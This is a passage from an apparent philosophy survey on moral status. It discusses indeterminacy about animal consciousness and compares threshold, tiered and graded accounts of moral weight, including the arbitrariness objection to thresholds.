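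### Two things "conscious" might refer to

The argument for radical indeterminacy starts from type-B materialism, David Chalmers's term for the view that experiences are physical but that we can't work out the facts about experience from the physical facts alone. Someone could know everything about a bat's nervous system and still be unable to deduce what the bat feels. Dualists take this gap as evidence that experience is non-physical. Type-B materialists usually say that the gap exists only in our thinking, because the concepts we use for our own experiences are cut off from the concepts we use for the physical world.

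This makes it hard to explain how "conscious" refers to one physical property and not another. Our beliefs about a thing normally help determine what our word for it refers to. The belief that platypuses are egg-laying mammals, for example, helps make "platypus" refer to platypuses. But we tend to think of consciousness as irreducible, impossible to explain physically, and fully revealed to the person who has it. A type-B materialist must say that much of this is false. The true beliefs that remain, such as that we often remember our experiences, are not specific enough to pick out one property. Deferring to experts doesn't help either. A patient can talk about arthritis while misunderstanding what it is because doctors know, but textbooks on consciousness refer us back to our own experiences.

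According to Birch, the most a type-B materialist can say is that "conscious" refers to whatever property is present in exactly those states of our own that we are disposed to call conscious. Papineau argues that at least two properties fit this description. One, which Birch calls F, is functional and might be the entry of information into a global workspace. The other, N, is the neural mechanism that carries out this function in humans, perhaps involving certain neurons in the prefrontal cortex and a sudden burst of activity across the rest of the cortex. F and N always occur together in humans, so introspection could not make the word refer to only one of them.

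Some other animals may have F without N. The neocortex evolved after the ancestors of mammals had split off from other lineages, so N is probably found only in mammals. F may also be present in birds, fish, octopuses and insects, whose brains do the same job with different parts. If there is no fact about whether "conscious" refers to F or to N, there is also no fact about whether animals with F but not N are conscious. Ned Block also thinks we can't tell whether consciousness is F or N, but he assumes there is a fact about it, so on his view our doubt about whether a trout is conscious is ordinary ignorance.

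Peter Carruthers reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone might call certain places "that sort of neighbourhood" when all of them have both little poverty and few guns. To find out which feature she means, we could take her to a country where some neighbourhoods have only one of the two and ask whether they are that sort. Even if we never do this, there may be a fact about what she would say. Carruthers thinks we learn to apply "conscious" to our own experiences in the same way, as "that sort of thing". To extend the test to a fish, we would have to give someone the fish's mental states and ask whether they were that sort of thing. Carruthers argues that there is no fact about what the person would answer.

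Nicholas Shea has suggested breaking the tie by taking a word to refer to whatever property explains why the predictions we make with it succeed. If we correctly predict that litter in "that sort of neighbourhood" will soon disappear, and low poverty explains why but the lack of guns doesn't, the phrase refers to neighbourhoods with little poverty. We also make successful predictions using the idea of consciousness. For example, you will probably remember seeing something later if you saw it consciously, and probably won't if you saw it only unconsciously.

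Birch doubts that this can separate F from N, because N is how the human brain carries out F. If F's links to the functions of memory explain why we remember what we consciously see, then N's links to the neurons that carry out those functions explain it equally well. The two explanations are at different levels and don't compete. A prediction would favour F only if it succeeded in creatures without N, such as insects. But we can't count a prediction about an insect's conscious experience as a success unless we already assume that the insect is conscious, and therefore that "conscious" refers to F.

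Birch does think that Shea's proposal may help with another of Carruthers's worries, which is whether "conscious" refers to having a global workspace of some kind or to having one with the particular design of the human workspace. Both are functional properties, and one may explain our successful predictions better than the other. *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts* (2006), however, finds several problems with Papineau's version of the case for indeterminacy and concludes that it fails.

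If the argument succeeds, it affects far more than a few transitional animals. Suppose the agent must choose between treating one dog and two trout, and trout have F but not N. Treating the dog is worth 10 on either meaning, while treating the trout is worth 20 if "conscious" refers to F and 0 if it refers to N. These are the same numbers as for the borderline pair, but this choice is an everyday one. The row from sponge to dog also becomes a poor model of the problem, because the animals may have no single order. An octopus, for example, might have more of F than a shrew but no N.

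### From indeterminate consciousness to indeterminate status

To reach an ethical conclusion, Birch needs to link consciousness to moral status, and he chooses a link that most people can accept. Interests that register in a being's conscious experience, for instance as pain or pleasure, deserve higher priority than the interests of a being that behaves similarly but isn't conscious. This leaves open whether non-conscious beings matter at all, and whether "higher priority" means more weight or absolute precedence.

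For many animals, the only open question is whether they consciously experience what happens to them. In a 2021 study, Robyn Crook injected pygmy octopuses with acetic acid. They groomed the injured spot until she gave them a local anaesthetic. They also came to avoid chambers where they had been injured and to prefer chambers where they had received the anaesthetic. Animal welfare scientists widely regard such behaviour as evidence of pain. Sceptics reply that an animal could represent an injury as bad without feeling anything. If it is indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to F or N, the question of whether these animals are conscious may have no answer. It would then be indeterminate whether the interests of many birds, fish, crabs, insects and octopuses deserve the higher priority. Birch examines four rules for acting in such cases and finds all of them troubling.

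Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), draws a more drastic conclusion, that consciousness probably isn't an especially important ground of moral status at all. Dung, in *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience* (2024), sets out the argument from indeterminacy in three premises, which go roughly as follows:

1. For a wide range of beings, it is indeterminate whether they are conscious.
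2. If consciousness is the ground of moral status, it is then also indeterminate, for a wide range of beings, whether they have moral status.
3. It is not indeterminate, for a wide range of beings, whether they have moral status.

It follows that consciousness is not the ground of moral status.

Kammerer defends the first premise with the F and N argument and with a more general one. No other species will have exactly the process that makes us conscious. Some animals may spread information through the brain without a cortex, and others may have a cortex but no language system to receive the information. Nothing determines how similar an animal's process must be to ours, or in which respects, so in many cases calling the animal conscious will be a choice about how to use the word. He notes that some materialists could avoid this conclusion. For example, integrated information theory arguably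 gives every object a definite degree of consciousness. But it also implies that some very simple physical networks are more conscious than people, which would make consciousness an unlikely source of moral status.

Dung's main reply is that widespread indeterminacy follows only from type-B materialism. Type-A materialists deny any special gap between physical facts and facts about experience. They think our concept of consciousness is already a concept of something physical or functional. We believe, for example, that a creature that reports an object is usually conscious of it, and that a machine that merely looks up its responses in a table is not conscious. Beliefs like these could help fix what "conscious" refers to, much as "the clear liquid that freezes at 0 °C" picks out water, whose underlying nature is H₂O. If the property they pick out is a natural kind, most animals will clearly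 have it or clearly lack it, and only mild indeterminacy would remain.

Replying to Dung in *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) concedes that he had overlooked some type-A views of this sort, but he still thinks widespread indeterminacy is probable. He also objects that Dung's claim, that consciousness sometimes contributes to moral status, is too weak. Kammerer wants to know whether consciousness contributes more than the most similar non-conscious states do. He points out that being a male human arguably contributes to a man's having rights, but no more than being a female human contributes to a woman's having them.

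Type-A materialism may not remove the choice between F and N either. Birch considers a version of it called analytic functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do. Its defenders could say that "conscious" has two meanings, one referring to a function and the other to whatever neural state performs that function in humans. Ethicists would then have to choose which meaning matters, and a trout's moral status would depend on their choice. Dung's reply works only if our beliefs about consciousness favour one of these meanings.

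Dung argues that type-B materialism, the claim that consciousness matters morally, and the view that moral status is mostly determinate can't all be right, and that type-B materialism is the most doubtful of the three. He doesn't claim to show that type-A materialism is true. Birch rejects one version of this kind of argument, saying that it would be wishful thinking to reject a theory of mind because it puts ethics in a bleak position. Dung can answer that he has independent reasons to think that consciousness matters, such as how much worse surgery is without an anaesthetic. He gives less support for the view that moral status is mostly determinate. Like Kammerer, he defends it mainly by pointing out that our decisions would otherwise be arbitrary. That would be inconvenient, but it doesn't show that there is a fact about whether each trout has moral status.

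Both of them accept the third premise, but it may be the weakest of the three. Kammerer admits that a full defence would take much more than he offers, and that people who doubt that there are objective moral facts may reject the premise. Dung accepts that moral status is sometimes indeterminate, just as how much someone ought to give to charity sometimes is. But if a little moral indeterminacy is acceptable, it is unclear why a lot of it would be impossible rather than just harder to live with. Birch continues to work on the practical problem, and in *Sentience and the science-policy nexus* (2025) he describes his book *The Edge of Sentience* as being about what to do when a decision forces us to draw a pragmatic line.

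Finally, Dung argues that basing moral status on something other than consciousness wouldn't eliminate borderline cases. Some philosophers base it on preferences or rationality, and Levy (2024), in *Consciousness Ain't All That*, argues for taking functional properties seriously as its basis. If materialism is true, all of these have borderline cases too, as autonomy does.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects consciousness as the basis of moral status because of mild indeterminacy. It doesn't help against radical indeterminacy, which arises because type-B materialists can't use our beliefs about consciousness to fix what the word refers to. Someone who bases moral status on preferences can define a preference by how it guides choices, so an octopus may have preferences whatever its neurons are like. If type-B materialism is true, then, these rivals have an advantage over consciousness.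 But they don't provide a sharp boundary, and Kammerer warns against replacing consciousness with another property that would divide creatures into two classes.

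## Choosing between a threshold, tiers and a scale

Philosophers who agree on which property confers moral status still have to decide how much status each amount of it confers. A dog may be more self-aware than a mouse, but this gives it higher status only if status rises between their two levels of self-awareness. The answer also affects where borderline cases arise and how much status is at stake in them.

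### Smaller interests and lesser weight

People often say that animals matter less than humans. They may mean that an animal has less to gain or lose, or that its interests count for less even when it has as much to lose. DeGrazia and Joseph Millum distinguish these claims in *Moral Status* (2021). They compare a cat and a healthy adult human, each confined to a single house. Confinement harms both, but it normally harms the human more, because humans have projects and relationships that take them outside. So confining the human can be worse even if equal harms count equally.

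Suppose a person and a mouse each have a toothache. Each loses 2 units of welfare from the pain. The person also can't work or enjoy a conversation, which lowers their welfare by another 8. If their interests have equal weight, curing the person is worth 10 and curing the mouse is worth 2. The values would be the same if each lost 10 from the toothache but the mouse had a moral weight of 0.2, since 0.2 × 10 = 2. To tell the two claims apart, we need a case where we know both lose the same amount. If each loses 2, the cures are worth 2 and 2 under equal weight, but 2 and 0.4 under the lower weight.

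Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, calls the equal-weight view unitarianism and rejects it. In *How to Count Animals, more or less*, he considers a person and a mouse with equally painful toothaches and judges it more important to cure the person. Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees about the case but thinks our judgement reflects everything else that a toothache spoils for a person. He instead imagines a person and a dog who each stub a toe while doing nothing in particular. The pains are equal, fade quickly and are immediately forgotten. To Lloyd they seem equally important. Kagan at first agreed but later leaned towards thinking the human's pain counts for more, though he finds this less compelling than his judgement about the toothaches. Lloyd admits that his case doesn't rule out every way of giving animals less weight, because moral weight might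 make a noticeable difference only to serious harms.

Someone who accepts both claims would value curing the mouse's toothache at 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, compared with 10 for the person's. The philosopher Nicolas Delon objects that this counts the same thing twice, because an animal's limited capacity for welfare both makes its interests smaller and makes them count for less. Kagan could avoid the objection by basing the weight on something else, such as agency. Brouwer and van der Deijl, in *All Animals are Equal, but Some More than Others?*, read him as ultimately basing moral standing on agency, a premise they reject.

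Neither claim is about vagueness. DeGrazia and Millum think that insects, if sentient at all, probably feel very little. A mosquito that definitely felt faint discomfort would be clearly sentient but have very little at stake. By contrast, it is indeterminate whether animal 450 has any felt interest to weigh.

### Five shapes

Let *d* be the degree to which a being has the status-conferring property, from 0 to 10, and let *w* be the moral weight of its interests, from 0 to 1. For illustration, *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* puts a dolphin at 4, a three-year-old child at 6 and an adult at 10. We can add a mouse at 2. The rules below are examples, and a philosopher could accept the shape of any of them with different numbers.

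| Shape | Example of a rule for *w* | Mouse (2) | Dolphin (4) | Child (6) | Adult (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 0 below 5; 1 from 5 up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Several tiers | 0 below 1; 0.2 from 1; 0.5 from 3; 1 from 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Rising line | *d*/10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Flattening curve | 1.2*d*/(*d* + 2) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Scale, then equality | *d*/5 below 5; 1 from 5 up | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |

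A single number for moral status doesn't show both which protections a being has and how much weight they carry. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) distinguishes giving beings the same protections with different weights from giving them different protections. For example, a requirement to obtain consent might apply only above some threshold, while basic protections of welfare apply more widely. Timmer (2023), in *On the Idea of Degrees of Moral Status*, points out that one being may have more rights than another even though its rights are easier to override, so there may be no single ranking of the two.

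### One threshold

Peter Singer, a utilitarian, puts the threshold at sentience, which is close to 0 rather than at 5. On his view, all sentient beings have equal status, and their comparable interests count equally. If two pains are equally bad for those who feel them, it is hard to see why the more intelligent sufferer's pain should matter more.

Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, requires a being to be the "subject of a life" to have moral status. On one reading, this takes some awareness of oneself over time, which Regan attributed to at least all normal mammals aged one or over. In his view, all subjects of a life have equal status, however sophisticated they are. He feared that grading their value would let people use the less gifted for the benefit of the more gifted.

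Rawls's threshold is higher. He calls moral personality a range property and compares it to being inside a circle, since a point near the edge is just as much inside as one at the centre. *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains that citizens who are unusually good at applying principles of justice may be better suited to offices that call for impartiality, but they have no greater claim on the state's institutions than anyone else. Allen Buchanan puts the threshold at the capacity for mutual accountability, the ability to give others reasons and respond to theirs. Someone who reasons unusually well is accountable to others in the same way as they are to her, so she has no higher status.

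A single threshold is the simplest way to make people equal, though critics call any exact line arbitrary. The main problem with a high threshold is that infants and people with severe cognitive disabilities may fall below it. A low threshold includes these humans but also a great many animals, which is awkward if everyone above it has strong rights. DeGrazia and Millum imagine a family with two children whose house is full of rodents that probably carry disease. Every non-lethal method of removing the rodents has failed. DeGrazia and Millum think the family is permitted to kill them, which would be hard to justify if rodents had the same right to life as the children. Singer's version is less vulnerable to this objection because it lets the family weigh the rodents' interests against the children's.

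With one threshold, all the borderline cases lie around a single line, and each gets either full moral weight or none. If the threshold is vague and could go anywhere from 4 to 6, a being at 5 has a weight of 1 on some sharpenings and 0 on others. Choosing sentience as the property, as Singer does, moves the problem down to animals like number 450. Singer still has to decide what to do about jellyfish, though not whether a dolphin is a person.

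### Several tiers

Jeff McMahan's account of killing is the best-known tiered view. On his account, killing a being with psychological capacities above a certain threshold is worse than killing one below it. He describes a "morality of respect" for persons and a "morality of interests" that covers all sentient beings.

Lloyd explains why McMahan is drawn to a threshold. Murdering someone who would have had an extremely happy life seems no worse than murdering someone who would have been moderately happy, but it would be worse if the wrongness of killing depended only on what the victim loses. So persons seem to have a protection that doesn't vary with the value of their future. McMahan finds it implausible that animals have an equally strong protection, and a threshold lets him hold both views. He accepts that some severely impaired humans then lack this protection, which Lloyd thinks most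 people would find implausible.

DeGrazia and Millum argue that a two-level view is unstable if it gives extra weight to the interests of those on the upper level. If persons' interests count for more because persons have greater capacities, then a dog's interests should count for more than a mouse's for the same reason. Adding a level for dogs raises the same question about monkeys and turtles, and the tiers end up as a scale. To avoid this, a defender of the two-level view must explain why greater capacities matter at some points and not at others. McMahan's pair of murders suggests that a different principle governs killing persons, but it doesn't explain why that principle starts to apply at any particular level of capacity.

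More tiers mean more boundaries, so more beings are likely to be borderline cases, but less depends on each boundary. In the table, a being near 3 has a weight of either 0.2 or 0.5, which is better than either 0 or 1. McMahan gives "intermediate moral status" to beings when it would be arbitrary to say either that they have enough autonomy or that they lack it. This adds another tier, whose edges are also vague.

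Intermediate status is also different from indeterminate status. A being with intermediate status might have a definite weight of 0.5. A borderline case of a single threshold has a weight of 1 on some sharpenings and 0 on the rest. Treating indeterminate status as intermediate changes the account of moral status, so it needs a moral argument.

### A line or a curve

Kagan argues that moral status is graded because the features that ground it come in degrees. Unless something prevents it, he thinks, we should expect beings with more of these features to count for more. He holds that any autonomy gives a being some rights, and that more autonomy makes those rights stronger. On his view, an elephant's interests count for more than a lizard's comparable interests.

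Lloyd describes how a graded right might work. An agent may inflict a harm of size *h* only if doing so produces a benefit of at least *m* × *h*, where *m* rises with the victim's status. If *m* is 10 for a person and 2 for a mouse, a harm of 3 requires a benefit of at least 30 when the victim is the person and at least 6 when it is the mouse.

In *The moral status of conscious subjects*, Shepherd reaches a graded view by first asking what makes a mental life valuable. He answers that it is the richness of a being's conscious experience, provided some of it feels good or bad. Richness depends on how many kinds of experience the being can have, how much it can combine in a single experience, and how well its experiences make sense together over time. He thinks it isn't obvious that humans rank above many other animals. Richness also has no obvious upper limit, so he doubts we need the idea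 of full moral status. Kagan also accepts that there could be beings with a higher status than ours, and says this shouldn't bother us.

Many more people are bothered that a rising line ranks human beings. In the table, the child's interests have only 0.6 of the weight of an adult's. Ordinary adults also differ in their capacities, so they would have slightly different statuses. Kagan calls this the problem of normal variation. He replies that the differences between ordinary adults are trivial compared with the difference between a fly and a person, so we may be justified in ignoring them. He adds that people's limited ability to judge capacities may justify using a few broad levels, with all ordinary adults on the same level.

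The first reply makes the ranking less harmful but doesn't remove it. If two patients with weights of 0.98 and 0.99 would gain equally from the last dose of a drug, the scale always favours the second. Kagan can say that doctors should disregard such a small difference, but many people object to the claim that there is any difference.

A flattening curve shrinks the gaps near the top. Adults at 9 and 10 have weights of 0.9 and 1 on the line but about 0.98 and 1 on the curve. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that the curve never becomes perfectly flat, so it still can't make people equal. This curve also gives the dolphin 0.8 and the mouse 0.6, which few people who want to rank humans above animals would accept. One could draw a curve that stays low until it reaches humans and then bends sharply, but one would have to explain why it bends there.

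Humans with severe cognitive impairments are a harder case, because the difference in capacities isn't trivial. Kagan gives some extra status to anyone who could have been a person, and the amount increases with how easily they could have been one. Someone who suffered brain damage before birth could easily have been a person, whereas a dog could have been one only if the world had been very different.

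Lloyd considers defending this by saying that bad luck shouldn't lower anyone's moral status so much. He responds by comparing two poor children. One child's parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before the birth, and the other's family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich but has no stronger claim to help. It is therefore unclear why coming close to having the capacity to reason should raise a being's moral status.

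Lloyd concludes that anyone who ranks humans above animals faces a dilemma. Either some impaired humans rank far below other people, or status depends on facts so remote from a being's actual capacities that it is hard to see why they matter. The dilemma affects high thresholds and tiers as well as scales. Unitarians avoid it as long as the impaired human is sentient, because they count the equal interests of sentient beings equally, whatever their other capacities.

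The rising line has an advantage in handling vagueness, because its borderline cases include beings at the very bottom, which have little status to lose. A being at 0.1 would have a weight of 0.01. The curve is steeper at the bottom and gives the same being about 0.057, so unclear cases there matter nearly six times as much. Vagueness also arises higher up, because autonomy involves several abilities and nothing may settle exactly how to combine them into one number. A being could be at 3 on one reasonable method and at 4 on another, which would give it a weight of 0.3 or 0.4 on the line. This probably affects most animals, but each only a little.

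The line helps much less with the trout. A trout might have quite rich experiences and stand at 3 if "conscious" refers to a function, but it stands at 0 if the word refers to the neural mechanism behind that function in humans. A graded account makes unclear cases unimportant only when they also involve very little of the property.

### A scale below a threshold

Mary Anne Warren combines a scale with a threshold. Lovering (2004), in *Mary Anne Warren on "Full" Moral Status*, finds a similar principle in the work of several philosophers. On this view, moral status rises in proportion to the relevant properties up to a threshold. Beings above it have full moral status, and for Warren they have it equally. A dolphin can then count for more than a mouse, while a child and an adult count the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* suggests that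 this is attractive because common sense might come to accept degrees of status below the threshold but would resist degrees above it.

It is hard to explain why the same kind of difference matters on one side of the line and not on the other. In the table, the mouse and the dolphin are 2 apart and have different weights, while the child and the adult are 4 apart and have the same weight.

Shepherd quotes DeGrazia as saying in 2007 that the most plausible way to give some sentient beings less consideration is a sliding scale based on cognitive, emotional and social complexity. Douglas writes in *Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* that DeGrazia later tentatively defended a view on which all sentient beings have the same moral status, though agents owe more to some of them.

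DeGrazia and Millum treat interests and rights differently. They give equal weight to the comparable interests of all sentient beings, but persons also have rights that usually protect them from being sacrificed for a greater total benefit. By "person" they mean someone who understands her life as something like a story, and rights protect the long projects in such a life. They imagine Abe, a former rower who has just become a father and wants above all to raise his family. His country conscripts him to train far from home for the Olympics, which ruins the plan he had organized his life around as well as depriving him of some pleasant days.

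But awareness of one's own past and future comes in degrees. A two-year-old may try to do well at toilet training so that his mother will be pleased when she gets home, and a dog may hide a bone to fetch later. DeGrazia and Millum give such beings weaker rights, whose strength depends on how much of this awareness they have. Their view avoids the claim that a cat's pain matters less than an equal human pain, but it doesn't fully protect all humans. DeGrazia and Millum have principled reasons for giving rights to infants who will grow up, but for other infants and severely impaired people they rely partly on how society would react. They admit that in a society with different attitudes some of these humans would lack the protection of rights.

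A scale that rises to the threshold also makes the vagueness of the threshold matter less. Suppose again that the threshold could be anywhere from 4 to 6. A being at 5 has a weight of 1 if the threshold is 4 and 5/6, or about 0.83, if it is 6. With a single threshold and no weight below it, the being's weight would be either 1 or 0. The benefit is smaller if status jumps at the threshold, as it does on the view that persons have far higher status than all other animals. The bottom of the scale also has borderline cases, as the threshold does.

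### Doing without the category

Benjamin Sachs and Oscar Horta would rather stop talking about moral status. Sachs thinks it obscures the real question of what attributes a being needs to have particular rights. Horta argues that if "moral status" only means that a being's interests deserve equal consideration, the term adds nothing useful. If it means that some beings' equal interests count for less, he thinks the idea has implausible implications. *The End of Personhood* similarly proposes dropping "personhood" from bioethics and asking directly how we ought to treat a being and why.

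DeGrazia and Millum agree that one can restate claims about moral status as claims about interests and obligations, but they find the term convenient. Clarke and Savulescu mention that it can also be used to connect what we owe a being with its non-moral capacities. According to the Stanford entry on cognitive disability, some disputes would remain without the term, such as how a small difference in capacities could bring a large difference in rights, and how people with very different capacities could have the same rights.

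Dropping the category doesn't remove the vagueness either. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that we would still have to say how much of a property is enough to give us moral obligations to a being. We would ask whether animal 450 has an interest in avoiding pain instead of whether it has moral status. If having that interest requires consciousness, and it is indeterminate whether the animal is conscious, the new question also has no settled answer.

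The proposal can still make some decisions easier, because it replaces one question with several. An animal may clearly have an interest in avoiding pain while being a borderline case of having plans for its future. The question of whether it has full moral status may have no answer, but nobody needs one to decide whether to give it a painkiller. This doesn't help the agent with the single treatment, because the only interest at stake for her borderline animals is in pain relief, and they are borderline cases of feeling pain.

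## Placing a threshold when no exact point can be justified

Anyone who says a being needs enough of some property to have moral status, or full moral status, must say how much is enough. Few philosophers name an exact amount, and any exact amount seems hard to defend. In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, published online in November 2025, Giacomo Floris and Dick Timmer argue that nobody can justify an exact amount. They conclude that we should keep thresholds but let much less depend on them.

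### The arbitrariness objection

Suppose a being has full moral status if its autonomy reaches degree 5 on the scale from 0 to 10. A being at 4.9 then falls short, though it is almost exactly like a being at 5. Floris and Timmer state that on any threshold account, some degree *x* of the property gives a being moral status (or a higher tier of it) and some slightly lower degree does not, though nothing about the small difference justifies this. They therefore call the threshold arbitrary, meaning that its level lacks sufficient justification.

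This problem resembles the sorites puzzle, but solving that puzzle would not solve it. If epistemicists are right, "has enough autonomy" has an exact boundary, and someone who knew everything could tell us that it lies at, say, 4.93. We could still ask her why a being at 4.93 should matter so much more than a being at 4.92.

Floris and Timmer's objection applies even when everyone agrees that the chosen property is morally relevant, because it is about how much of the property is required. Singer, by contrast, calls it arbitrary to base moral status on belonging to the human species because he thinks species is morally irrelevant.

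### Vague rather than arbitrary

The usual answer is that the threshold is vague, but acceptably so. Buchanan, who puts the threshold at the capacity for mutual accountability, admits that it may have a "fuzzy lower boundary" but points out that some beings clearly have the capacity. Christiano (2014), in *Rationality, Equal Status and Egalitarianism*, thinks there must be a huge difference in capacity between beings below the threshold and beings at it, and a negligible difference between beings at it and beings far above it. But he too allows that the threshold can be vague enough that we don't know exactly when we have crossed it.

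Floris and Timmer strengthen this answer before they reject it. They compare moral status to the voting age. Almost everyone agrees that 3 is too young and 30 is too old, and we might narrow the range to between 16 and 21. Choosing 18 within that range is arbitrary, but the range itself isn't, because there are good reasons not to let three-year-olds vote. Similarly, there might be good reasons to put the unclear range for moral status around 5 rather than 1 or 9. Only our treatment of the few beings inside the range would then be arbitrary, and a rule of caution could guide it.

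### Whether the unclear range has edges

Floris and Timmer first reply that an unclear range has cut-offs too. If the range runs from 4 to 6, it is indeterminate whether a being at 4 has moral status, while a being at 3.99 definitely lacks it. We can ask what justifies this difference, just as we asked about 5 and 4.9. They think these cut-offs must exist, because otherwise the unclear range would spread in both directions until it covered the whole scale.

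Anyone who accepts higher-order vagueness will deny that the unclear range begins at an exact point, because on that view "borderline" is itself vague. But lacking an exact boundary doesn't make the range extend to every case.

Describing such a range without drawing lines somewhere is harder. Bobzien (2013), in *Higher-Order Vagueness and Borderline Nestings*, quotes Mark Sainsbury's account of the usual picture, a hierarchy of classes. We start with three classes, the clear cases at each end and the borderline cases between them, separated by two lines. If these lines seem too sharp, we put a new borderline class around each, which gives five classes and four lines. Each further stage replaces the old lines with twice as many new ones, so stage *n* has 2ⁿ + 1 classes and 2ⁿ lines. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on vagueness makes the same point as Floris and Timmer, that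 any finite number of intermediate classes only delays the sharp line. The hierarchy can therefore never have a last stage. A row of a thousand animals could not fill even the tenth stage, which has 1,025 classes, though a continuous scale of degrees could.

Bobzien thinks this picture confuses two ways of using the word "borderline". Someone sorting coloured patches might put the blue ones in one box, the green ones in another, and the ones in between in a third. The third box is a category of its own, so it has edges. But someone might also call a patch borderline blue just because there is no telling whether it is blue, without putting it in a third category. Bobzien argues that only the second use fits the sorites puzzle, and that it allows a coherent kind of higher-order vagueness with no clear borderline cases. There would then be no class of such cases whose edges needed justifying.

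In recent work described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Kit Fine thinks that a row of cases can be indeterminate without any one of them being borderline in itself. If we ask someone about each animal in turn from the sponge to the dog, she must suspend judgement somewhere, but she need not do so at any particular animal. The entry compares this to the bubble in a spirit level, which is always somewhere but can move. If Fine is right, the unclear range has no fixed edges, and animal 450 is not a borderline case in the sense we have been assuming.

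So the first reply works only against people who treat borderline beings as a third class. Floris and Timmer do this themselves when they define a vague threshold as one with a set of degrees for which status is indeterminate, since a set has exact members. Still, their reply raises a problem for any special rule for borderline beings. A rule of caution has to start applying somewhere, and wherever it starts, two nearly identical animals will get different treatment. But defenders of vague thresholds had already accepted arbitrariness in how we treat animals.

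### How much depends on the line

The second reply, from Floris and Timmer, is that principles should not rest on a vague line when so much is at stake. A parent can tell a child "You can play outside until it gets dark" because a few minutes either way don't matter. Much more depends on moral status, and McMahan once described the threshold for respect as "not so much a line as a chasm". Floris and Timmer argue that a vague line would require us to treat very similar beings very differently without sufficient reason.

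This goes too far as a general claim about vague lines. It can be vague whether a ferry is seaworthy, and lives may depend on it. Timmer (2021), in *Thresholds in Distributive Justice*, accepts vague lines in another area where the stakes are high. He discusses theories on which everyone should have enough of certain goods, for example so that nobody starves. He allows the exact level of "enough" to be unclear, provided there are further principles for handling the unclear levels, perhaps by treating them as too low.

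The ferry and the poverty line may be less troubling because little changes at the line itself. A ferry that only just counts as seaworthy is barely safer than one that only just fails. But a threshold for full moral status is supposed to make a great difference by itself, and it seems disproportionate for a tiny difference in capacity to have that effect. McMahan (2008) raises this problem for his own earlier account of killing in *Challenges to Human Equality*. Each of us began life below the threshold and our capacities grew gradually, so it is hard to believe that one small improvement suddenly made us everyone else's moral equal.

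This objection is better than the one about edges because it doesn't depend on any theory of vagueness. Replacing the line with a narrow unclear range doesn't answer it if beings at the two ends of the range still have vastly different status.

### Properties without a threshold

We could avoid choosing an amount by basing moral status on an all-or-nothing property. But many such properties, like Rawls's moral personality, depend on having enough of something else. This isn't a problem when a law of nature or a convention explains the threshold. Laws of nature explain why an engine overheats at a particular temperature, and a student passes a test at a particular mark because people have agreed on it. Floris and Timmer argue that moral status has neither kind of explanation. They say that no law of nature links a certain degree of rationality to being a person, and that if convention fixed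 the line, a society could use it to justify excluding people with disabilities.

Other all-or-nothing properties might depend only on further all-or-nothing properties. Paul Taylor, an environmental philosopher, gives moral status to every living thing because each is a "teleological center of life", able to preserve itself, pursue its own good, reproduce its kind and adapt to changes around it. Floris and Timmer ask why these abilities, and not a slightly different set, should be required. This seems easier to answer than why a threshold should be at 5 rather than 4.9. Most mules can't reproduce but plainly preserve themselves, which is a reason to leave reproduction off the list. No comparable reason favours one of two neighbouring degrees over the other.

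Ebert (2018), in *Mental-Threshold Egalitarianism*, concludes that equal moral status must rest on an all-or-nothing property that isn't defined by a threshold on a scale, and tentatively suggests the capacity for phenomenal consciousness. This works only if consciousness has no borderline cases. Floris and Timmer consider a related idea, that simpler capacities produce the status-conferring property only when they "click" together in the right way. They find this more plausible for consciousness than for autonomy, though it would still need an explanation of why only certain combinations click. Even if Ebert's suggestion succeeds, it gives every conscious animal the same moral status as a person, so it doesn't help philosophers who want a threshold that separates persons from other animals.

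Kagan avoids choosing an amount by saying that any autonomy at all gives a being some rights. Kirby (2024), in *The Problem of Basic Equality*, illustrates the difference with length, since being more than ten metres long requires a cut-off but simply having a length does not. Floris and Timmer object that having any autonomy at all still requires certain amounts of the abilities that autonomy depends on. Physicists can explain why water freezes at 0 °C, but nobody has a similar explanation of where autonomy begins.

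Even if the exact starting point is arbitrary, this does little damage to Kagan's view, because a being with barely any autonomy would have barely any status. Floris and Timmer's other objection is more serious. If status rises with autonomy, people have unequal status, but if it doesn't, any being with any autonomy has the same status as an ordinary adult, even Arneson's simple creature, which sets only a few ends in its life.

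### Intermediate status

In his 2002 book, McMahan gave the same intermediate status to every being in the grey area around his threshold, which replaces one big jump with two smaller ones. McMahan later called that view crude and proposed one with two thresholds and a gradual rise between them:

- Below the lower threshold are conscious beings that clearly lack self-consciousness, rationality and autonomy. An agent may sacrifice one of them whenever doing so prevents a greater harm.
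- Above the upper threshold are beings that clearly have these capacities. They have "maximum inviolability", which means that an agent may sacrifice an innocent one only to prevent a vastly greater harm to others at the same level.
- Between the thresholds are very young children, many people with severe cognitive impairments and some animals. The greater a being's capacities, the greater the harm an agent must prevent in order to justify sacrificing it.

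McMahan gives no numbers, but we can add some using Lloyd's multiplier *m*, the number of units of benefit needed to justify each unit of harm. Suppose the thresholds are at 3 and 7, and *m* rises evenly between them from 1 to 10. For a being at 5, *m* is 5.5, so an agent may inflict a harm of 2 on it only to produce a benefit of at least 11. A child at 6.9 already has an *m* of about 9.8, so reaching 7 makes little difference.

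Ebert argues that intermediate status doesn't solve the problem. This is plausible for the version with one middle tier, because nearly identical beings can still be a whole tier apart. The gradual version does better. If the upper threshold could lie anywhere from 6.5 to 7.5, a being at 6.5 has an *m* of either 10 or 8. With a single threshold in the same range and an *m* of 1 below it, the being would have an *m* of either 10 or 1.

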